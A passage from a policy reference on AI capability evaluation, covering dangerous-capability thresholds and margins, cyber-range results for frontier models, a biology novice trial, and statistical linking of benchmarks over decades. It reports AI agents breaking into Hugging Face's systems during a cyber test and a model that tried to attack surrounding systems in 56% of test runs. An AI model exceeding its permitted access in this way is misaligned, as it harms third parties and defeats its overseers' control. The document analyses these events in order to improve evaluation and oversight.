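A threshold needs a harm scenario, the ability it requires, a test for that ability, a margin for error, and a response agreed in advance. Suppose a government fears that a small criminal group will shut down several hospitals in one week. Such a group now has too few skilled people to do this, so the relevant ability is attacking many networks with little human help. Evaluators could test it on simulated hospital networks. If a model succeeds, the agreed response might be to withhold it until outsiders have tested its safeguards.

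The margin is harder to set, because abilities keep growing between tests and safeguards take time to build. Suppose evaluators test every six months, safeguards take another three months, and the danger begins when models can reliably complete attacks that would take an expert 12 hours. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alarm level in one test, and the safeguards aren't ready until nine months later. If the length of tasks that models can reliably complete doubles every eight months, it grows 2.2-fold in those nine months, so the alarm level should be about five and a half hours. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows 3.8-fold, and the alarm level should be about three hours.

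Both doubling times are real estimates for cybersecurity tasks by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports estimates of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Evaluators who relied on the November figure would have set the alarm too high. At the faster pace, systems go from five and a half hours to 12 hours in about 5.3 months, less than the time between two tests.

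Companies have struggled with margins too. In its public log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin the policy mentioned, and that it could not predict such margins with confidence using its techniques.

### How three organisations define and test theirs

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chemical and biological thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and AISI's published cyber tests.

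| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower level | "High": meaningful help for novices with known weapons, or automated attacks on reasonably protected systems | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use known types of weapon | No levels; tracks how long and complex an attack a model can complete |
| Upper level | "Critical": help for experts with dangerous new weapons, or unaided attacks on well-protected systems | Replacing one of the few leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | None |
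| Test | Automated tests with pass marks set in advance, then closer study where needed | No detailed list of deciding tests in advance | Separate hacking tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks |
| Response | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Filters, access controls and security, extended to more uses at the upper level | Informs government and public advice on security |

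OpenAI has the most complete thresholds of the three. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and treats test results as lower bounds. Anthropic openly says it does not know which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but this uncertainty makes its decisions hard for outsiders to check. AISI has good tests, but the results don't automatically trigger any action, so a minister who reads them still has to decide what to do.

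The baseline for a limit matters as much as the level at which it is set. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. If it compared each model only with the previous one, five successive 20% improvements in a novice's chances of success would each look modest, but together they would multiply those chances by about 2.5.

Both companies have also changed how they describe their thresholds. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called OpenAI's High level for cyber vague and objected that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automated their work. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* later described High as including models that "meaningfully assist" with complex intrusions, which partly answers that objection. Anthropic, by contrast, appears to have narrowed its upper biological threshold in May 2026.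 According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, and now requires a model that can stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that gave such a team a lot of help without replacing the specialist might have met the old wording and would not meet the new one. A government that wants to compare 2026 with 2036 should therefore write its own definitions and keep reporting results against the old ones after any change.

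### How the limitation on cyberattacks fell

"The Last Ones", one of AISI's simulated networks (called cyber ranges), imitates a company network. An attack on it has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

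By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 in April. With so few attempts, the rise could be luck. However, it also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in 3 of 10, so a second company had matched the April result within weeks.

Nobody was defending these networks, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but says it cannot be sure about well-defended ones. Many clinics and small firms probably have weakly defended networks.

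OpenAI's evidence concerns harder targets. The company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical level on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 recent ones, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and turned them into working attacks.

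OpenAI's definition of Critical requires either attacks on "many" such systems or complete attacks that use new strategies, and there are few published examples. The company evidently used judgement as well as scores. That is reasonable when a false alarm causes some weeks of delay and a missed danger could do great harm, but an outsider can't reconstruct the decision from the published results.

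Because of the Critical rating, OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work with the model to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to more defenders later. When OpenAI tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. The 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse would still have to get past separate monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that its safeguards may also interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

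OpenAI also changed its training, partly because of the threshold. That summer, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches.

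In 2025 OpenAI said that at the Critical level it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, when Astra was possibly at that level, OpenAI still described the update as future work. It continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. Because it did specify safeguards, OpenAI can argue that this fits the rule, but it specified many of them after the alarm and judged them sufficient for release 25 days after it. People agree on responses in advance to avoid making such judgements under commercial pressure.

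OpenAI has since invited some outside scrutiny. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

### Whether the tests gave enough warning

The answer depends on who had to act. The table uses the rough lead times for policy decisions from earlier in this reference.

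| Who had to act | What they had to do | Warning they got | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before release | Restrict access and strengthen safeguards | The alarm came before release | Yes |
| OpenAI, during training | Secure the places where it trains and tests models | The alarm came when Astra already had the ability | No |
| Organisations with weak networks | Install updates in weeks, or replace old systems in five years or more | Five months from AISI's first completed range to Astra's Critical rating | Only for the updates |
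| Lawmakers | Pass a law in one to three years | Seven months from High to Critical | No |

In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart described how such warnings can fail. Developers look for precursors, which are easier abilities that should appear before the dangerous one, and hope for enough time between the two. But the dangerous ability may appear too soon after the precursor, or at the same time.

In cybersecurity there were plenty of precursors, but they came only a short time before the danger. OpenAI had been planning as though each new model might reach High, and AISI had published a rising trend. Yet OpenAI based its August announcement on tests from "the past few days" and a conclusion it had reached the night before. AISI's November estimate implied that the length of tasks would grow almost threefold in a year, and its February estimate implied almost sixfold, but the next two leading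 models exceeded both trends.

The Hugging Face break-in is more worrying than the short notice. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved, and Astra is the first model it has rated Critical, so models below that level caused the incident. The Critical threshold describes what a model can do to well-protected systems, but an agent that ignores its limits can do damage with less ability. OpenAI later ran a test based on the incident, without its usual safeguards, in which Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of cases and Astra in none. A threshold based only on ability would have rated Astra as the more dangerous of the two, so evaluators evidently need to measure what models tend to do as well as what they can do.

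AISI's separate hacking tasks are also too short to measure the next doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI deliberately kept its computing budget low. AISI is therefore building ranges with active defenders.

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that all leading developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that the company wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Developers can calculate perplexity throughout training, so they could use it to decide when to run more specific tests. It couldn't replace those tests, because developers can't tell from perplexity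 alone whether a model could take over a hospital's network.

### What a trial with 153 novices found about biology

A laboratory trial can test directly whether AI helps people do hands-on biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind by early 2026. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could search the internet, and one could also use leading language models with their safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together modelled how to produce a virus from its known genetic sequence.

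Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the true rate with AI could plausibly be between about 1.6% and 17%. The trial therefore doesn't establish either that AI helps novices finish or that it is harmless.

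Partial progress gives more information because so few people finished. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

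The trial also suggests why the benefit was small. The models gave usable instructions for routine procedures but often got specific sequences and materials wrong. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

If a government regards a doubling of novices' success as meaningful help, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. Real attackers might also have more time and motivation than these volunteers, as well as experienced friends, but nobody would give them a stocked laboratory.

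The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and later ones may help more. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, records that Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" the company's lower biological threshold, partly because its information could save even experts substantial time. This doesn't contradict the trial, whose models belonged to a generation that already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks but still helped novices little in the laboratory. Finding out whether that has changed requires trials with newer models.

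Such trials are too slow to guide a decision about releasing a model. This one ended in August 2025, and the paper is dated February 2026. They are most useful for showing which faster tests to trust. If evaluators ran a written test and a laboratory trial on each of several models, they could see whether a 10-point rise in the written score usually comes with more people finishing the laboratory work. Until someone does this, companies are right to keep their safeguards for known weapons, because the trial's results are far too uncertain to justify removing them.

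### Whether to measure these abilities first

Work on rare catastrophes may take effort away from harms that are already common. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 safety report to risks from the most advanced AI, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. They say that AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but that there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe they are. OpenAI's framework no longer tracks persuasion, because it doesn't fit the company's definition of severe harm.

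Evaluators can't use expected losses to decide which risk should take priority. Suppose AI-assisted fraud costs a country $2 billion every year, and an AI-assisted pandemic would cost it $5 trillion. The expected yearly loss from the pandemic is $5 billion if its yearly chance is 0.1%, which is more than the loss from fraud, but only $500 million if the chance is 0.01%, which is less. Nobody can estimate the chance accurately enough to tell which of these percentages is closer to the truth.

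Another objection is that society would have time to react. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that misuse is relatively low-stakes for models available only through the developer's servers, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse first and the developer could withdraw the model. This argument is plausible for most cybercrime. It fails if someone steals the model or the developer lets anyone download it, and it is much less reassuring about biology, where the first serious misuse might be an outbreak.

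The case for testing these abilities first is therefore strongest where people can't learn from early, small harms. It applies to capability tests before release, not to the whole research budget. Fraud and fake images need a different kind of evidence. We already know that AI can write a convincing scam message, so another test of that ability would add little. Governments lack reliable counts of victims and losses. They could get these from surveys, banks and police records without drawing on the virologists needed for biological weapons tests.

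Counting common harms still competes for money with testing for catastrophic ones, so a government should fund it separately and protect that budget when a new model causes alarm. Spending on cyber tests is easier to justify than spending on biological ones, because cyber tests also inform everyday protection. A test network that imitates a small, poorly defended company helps show how exposed such companies are to ordinary criminals, which is useful even if no one ever attempts a catastrophic attack.

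## Keeping evaluations useful over decades

AISI's longest hacking tasks and METR's longest software tasks were too short for the best models of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, most benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A government that plans school curricula may need results that stay comparable for fifteen years.

### How quickly targets expire

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI launched in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch declared the set saturated. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. But even if errors had hidden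 42% of correct solutions in 2025, the best score would have been only about 9% without them.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025. Its creators hoped it would be the last broad academic exam that AI needed. No leading model scored as high as 10% at launch. In November 2025, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools, and later models have done better.

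A saturated test can mislead people who keep using it. A ministry that relied on Tier 4 alone would see scores rise steeply until September 2026 and then stay flat, and might conclude that AI had stopped improving at mathematics.

### Three ways to keep results comparable

The OECD ties its scales to human abilities, so its description of level 4 in manipulation should mean the same in 2040 as it does now. However, evaluators will need new tests to decide whether a robot has reached that level. To collect such tests, the OECD set up an online repository where researchers can submit benchmarks for review.

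Five levels are coarse, so a system can improve a lot without moving up a level. If AI reached level 5 in language, the scale could not show any further progress, even progress that made AI much better at fraud. Human performance may change too, since people who rely on AI can lose skills. Evaluators should keep their original human results and also collect new ones.

Another remedy is to renew the tasks on a schedule. New tasks are less likely to have leaked, and they can reflect changes in real work. But if the best score falls from 60% to 50%, evaluators can't tell whether systems got worse or the tasks got harder unless the old and new sets share some tasks. A ministry with 300 tasks could replace the oldest 100 every year, so that successive years share 200.

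Running old systems on new tasks would also help, but developers withdraw old models. The ministry should store a few downloadable models, with the harness and software they need, so that someone can still test a 2026 model in 2046.

A third remedy uses statistics to put old and new tests on one scale.

| Remedy | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scales tied to human abilities | Levels keep their meaning for decades | Coarse, and end at human level |
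| Tasks renewed on a schedule | Fresh tasks that follow real work | Scores from different years are hard to compare |
| Statistical linking | Compares systems that never took the same test | Needs overlapping tests, and inherits their faults |

A long-running programme needs all three. Linking works only while someone keeps writing new tasks, and ministers will learn little from its numbers until someone relates them to what people can do.

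### How statistical linking works

Psychologists developed item response theory to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies its standard formula to AI:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

Here *P* is the expected score, *C* is the system's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *α* is its slope, which describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A system whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Rearranging the formula turns a score into a distance on the scale:

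*C* − *D* = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) / *α*.

Suppose a ministry writes a set of tasks in 2026 and defines their difficulty as 0, with a slope of 1. In 2030 it adds harder tasks with the same slope but keeps the old ones. By 2034 the old tasks are too easy, so it uses only the new ones.

| System | Score on 2026 tasks | Score on 2030 tasks | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2026 | 27% | Not tested | −1 |
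| Best of 2030 | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| Best of 2034 | Not tested | 73% | 3 |

With a slope of 1, a score of 73% means a system is one unit above the difficulty of the tasks, and 27% means one unit below. The 2030 system therefore has a capability of 1. It scored 27% on the new tasks, so their difficulty must be 2, which puts the 2034 system at 3. The ministry can say that capability rose by four units in eight years, although the first and last systems had no tasks in common. It can also predict that the 2026 system would have scored about 5% on the new tasks.

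The margin of error grows with each link. If each set has 100 tasks and the results are independent, the estimated gain of four units could be off by about 0.9 either way.

A leak would do more damage. Suppose the 2030 system had seen some of the old tasks during training and would otherwise have scored 50% on them. Its true capability would then be 0, the difficulty of the new tasks would be 1, and the 2034 system's capability would be 2. The leak would therefore exaggerate the capability of every later system by one unit, even if the new tasks never leaked. Evaluators should keep the shared tasks especially secure and check the link with a second set of shared tasks.

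### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known linked scale for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method, which links benchmarks through shared models instead of shared tasks. If several models were tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is. The study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

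Epoch now estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, with a range of plausible values for each. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale, which has no maximum.

The slope largely determines how long a benchmark stays useful. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. The last row of the table is based on Epoch's September 2026 estimate that the best models gain 14 points a year.

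| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |
| Time this takes | 2.5 years | 11 months |

A government that wants a long-lasting test should therefore include tasks of widely varying difficulty, although this makes the test worse at distinguishing between systems of similar capability.

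There is some evidence that the index captures more than any one benchmark. When Ho and colleagues used it to predict METR's time horizons for models they had set aside, it explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. This is reassuring about abilities that resemble METR's software tasks, but it is little evidence about others.

The most serious weakness for policy is that one number hides a system's strengths and limitations. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted, but they did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. Epoch also publishes indices for single fields such as mathematics, but its *Domain-specific ECI* warns that they can't be used to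 assess long-term trends.

The index also has the gaps and faults of its benchmarks. Ho and colleagues say that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Abilities that no benchmark measures don't affect the index, so it could rise for ten years while robots got no better at caring for people. Two AI models set the scale, so an ECI of 160 doesn't show how a system compares with a human accountant.

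Epoch's method is less reliable on very new and very old benchmarks. It overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones because few models do well on them. On old ones, where scores approach 100%, it counts a rise from 98% to 99% as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, although one lucky answer could add that last point on a 100-task benchmark. Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. As models improve, someone has to keep supplying harder benchmarks or the best models will no longer qualify.

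The links between evaluations can also be too weak. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation, describes how Anthropic built its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The two versions share so few results that their scores aren't directly comparable.

Ho and colleagues tested whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulations with moderate noise, it usually detected a doubling of speed within two or three months. But when nothing had changed, it still raised an alarm in 38% of simulations on average. If there were a 10% chance that progress had doubled in speed, and the method always detected a doubling, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 23%. Ho and colleagues sensibly recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. On real data, they found that progress became 1.95 times as fast from around April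 2024, just below their threshold for an alarm.

A ministry can avoid some of these problems by building its own index. Epoch's code is public, and Ho and colleagues suggest choosing benchmarks that suit the purpose or giving some of them more weight. The ministry should also keep all raw scores, because Epoch may revise the two fixed points, and splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence.

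### A stable core, targeted tests and an open search

No single set of tests can both stay the same for decades and follow the latest concerns, so a government can divide its programme into three parts. It might spend 40% of the budget on a stable core of tests, 45% on tests of the highest-ranked limitations, and 15% on an open search. These shares are a starting point, and a government with an urgent decision to make would spend more on targeted tests.

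The core should measure things that will matter whatever AI looks like in 2045. A good example is how much human time and money it takes to close a small firm's monthly accounts with AI's help, to a standard an accountant would accept. The software will change, but hours, dollars and errors will still mean the same thing. Ten or so jobs of this kind, including some physical ones, would give a minister a record that needs little explanation. Each job needs easy and hard versions, enough overlap between years to link the results, and a group of people who repeat it every few years.

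Targeted tests are used for a shorter time. They cover the limitations that rank highest on the five criteria, such as learning after training or help with biological weapons. Evaluators can redesign them whenever the decision they inform changes. A test that informs one law may need to last only three years.

In the open search, evaluators look for abilities that nobody listed. They could give skilled testers a new model and a month without instructions, collect reports from workers whose jobs have changed unexpectedly, and try the model on randomly chosen kinds of work. Random choice matters because experts tend to look where they already expect to find something. If AI has acquired an unlisted ability that affects one kind of work in fifty, a random sample of 50 kinds has a 64% chance of including at least one affected kind, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. Testers would still need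 to recognise the ability when they see it.

### When to add, drop and re-rank targets

Evaluators should agree on the rules for dropping a test before they know its results. Otherwise a minister might drop one because she expects the results to embarrass her.

| Event | Action |
|---|---|
| The open search finds an unlisted ability | Repeat the finding with a second harness, then apply the five ranking criteria |
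| A test will saturate before a new one could be ready | Commission harder tasks, and run both sets for at least two rounds |
| Systems reliably pass a target | Record it as a strength, and repeat a small sample every year |
| No plausible result would change a decision any longer | Stop the test, but store its tasks, answers, software and raw scores |
| People find a way to bypass a limitation | Test the result people get, and rank the limitation again |
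| A policy becomes cheaper, dearer or more urgent | Recalculate what the test is worth |

Evaluators often wait too long to replace a test. Suppose it takes a year to write and check new tasks, and the ministry wants them ready when the best score reaches 90%. If AI capability rises 14 points a year, work on a replacement has to begin when the best score is only about 32% for a benchmark whose scores rise as steeply with capability as ARC-AGI's. It can begin at about 75% for one whose scores rise as gradually as WeirdML's. If the ministry waited for 90% before starting, it would have no useful test for much of the following year.

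A test can also stop being useful long before it saturates. Burden argues that people evaluate systems to predict their later performance. By that standard, evaluators should replace a bookkeeping test if firms' error rates stop falling when its scores rise, even if the best score is only 40%.

An annual review of the ranking may be too slow. The International AI Safety Report originally appeared once a year, but it gained interim updates, as *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* explains in Transformer. Constant changes would also be bad because nobody could follow a trend. A reasonable compromise is to review the ranking every year and hold an extra review within a month if a score falls outside the range evaluators forecast. The extra review should cover only the targeted tests. Changes to the core should need an outside panel's approval, published reasons, and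 several years of overlap.

### What the OECD planned and what it has delivered

The OECD's AI and the Future of Skills project is the closest existing attempt at such a programme. In 2025 it published a timetable for keeping its indicators current. The table compares those plans with what the OECD showed on its project page in June 2026 and in related publications.

| Plan | Date the OECD gave | What it had published |
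|---|---|---|
| First update of the ratings | Start of 2026 | No revised ratings |
| First forecast of breakthroughs | 2026 | A scenario study for 2030, but no forecast of this kind |
| Monthly survey of experts | Recruitment in 2025, launch in 2026 | No panel or results |
| New tests | Workshop in 2026, development from 2027 | No tests, and none were due yet |

The OECD intended to forecast breakthroughs by having groups of experts study important research plans and judge which missing abilities might soon advance. The 2030 scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues don't replace this work, because without probabilities nobody will be able to check their accuracy. Forecasts would be much more useful if experts gave a probability and a date for each level on a scale, such as a 30% chance that AI reaches level 4 in social interaction by 2029.

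The OECD modelled its planned survey of experts on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, and wanted it to cover abilities that public benchmarks don't assess. The survey would suit social interaction and creativity. Experts can answer a survey in minutes, and if they respond to the same statements every month, changes in their answers could reveal progress long before anyone writes a benchmark. The answers would still be opinions, so evaluators should use them to decide where to test next.

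The OECD may have recruited a panel or held a workshop without announcing it on that page, so the missing results don't prove that it abandoned these plans. But neither the survey nor the forecasts were among the two priorities it named for 2026.

The OECD has done more to connect its indicators with jobs. In April 2026, its *AI's Implications for work* introduced a database of what AI means for different occupations, and the AI exposure measure appeared later that spring. The OECD designed the measure for looking five to ten years ahead and says it can be updated. The requirements of most occupations probably change more slowly than AI does, so this work will keep much of its value if someone updates the ratings.

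Delays of this kind are a reason to fund maintenance from the start. A new framework attracts attention and money, but the third update of its ratings probably won't. Before launching a test, a government could set aside money for several years of updates. It could also publish the date of the next update with every result.

### Whether publishing a target directs developers towards it

A government that publishes a list of what AI can't do also gives developers a list of goals. Developers might train their systems for the test, raising scores without improving the ability being tested. They might also give their systems the real ability sooner, which is worse if the ability is dangerous.

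There is some evidence that optimising for a test can make models look better than they are, and that it can produce real but narrow progress. Epoch AI says that developers of downloadable models seem to optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others do, which would make those models look closer to the best ones than they are. Benjie Holson set household challenges for humanoid robots, and a company solved them within months by training for them, which is an example of real but narrow progress. Neither example shows how much a government's list would add to what developers already want to do.

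The effect of listing an ability probably depends on the ability. AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to work on continual learning, long tasks and AI research, so a ministry that lists these will hardly change their plans. For a useful but neglected ability, such as reliable medical translation into Tigrinya, attracting developers is a benefit, and the ministry should publish as much as it can. The objection is strongest for dangerous abilities that have little commercial value.

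Private tasks are the usual defence against training for the test. The ministry can publish a description of the ability and some example tasks, and keep the real tasks secret. It can also check for narrow training by comparing a system's scores on the public and private tasks. If a system scores 85% on 100 public tasks and 60% on 100 private ones of equal difficulty, the 25-point gap is about twice the margin of error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

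Evaluation tasks are hard to keep secret, because evaluators who test a model on its developer's servers send the developer every task. To protect the most sensitive tasks, evaluators can use them only once, require the developer to delete them, or run the model on their own computers. Secrecy also makes faulty tasks harder to find, because outsiders can't inspect them. A few independent auditors should therefore check the private tasks, and evaluators should publish each set after retiring it, unless the tasks are dangerous.

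AI developers fund some of the evaluations used to measure their own models. OpenAI commissioned the original FrontierMath problems and had access to most of them and their solutions, as Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025. Outsiders couldn't easily rule out that OpenAI had trained its models on them, though access alone doesn't show that it did. Google DeepMind funded the study behind the ECI, and its staff helped write it, although Epoch AI's *Overview* states that Epoch has full rights over the index. Such arrangements are understandable when few others will pay. A government could instead fund tests from general taxes or a levy on developers, and give an independent body control of the tasks and the right to publish unfavourable results.

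Developers can still pursue an ability once they know a government considers it important, even if the evaluation's tasks are private and its funding is independent. For biological weapons, evaluators can publish the harm they want to prevent and whether a model has crossed the threshold, but share detailed scores only with people who need them to design safeguards. Ministers and the public would then know when the danger had grown, while potential attackers would learn little about which step the model had made easier.
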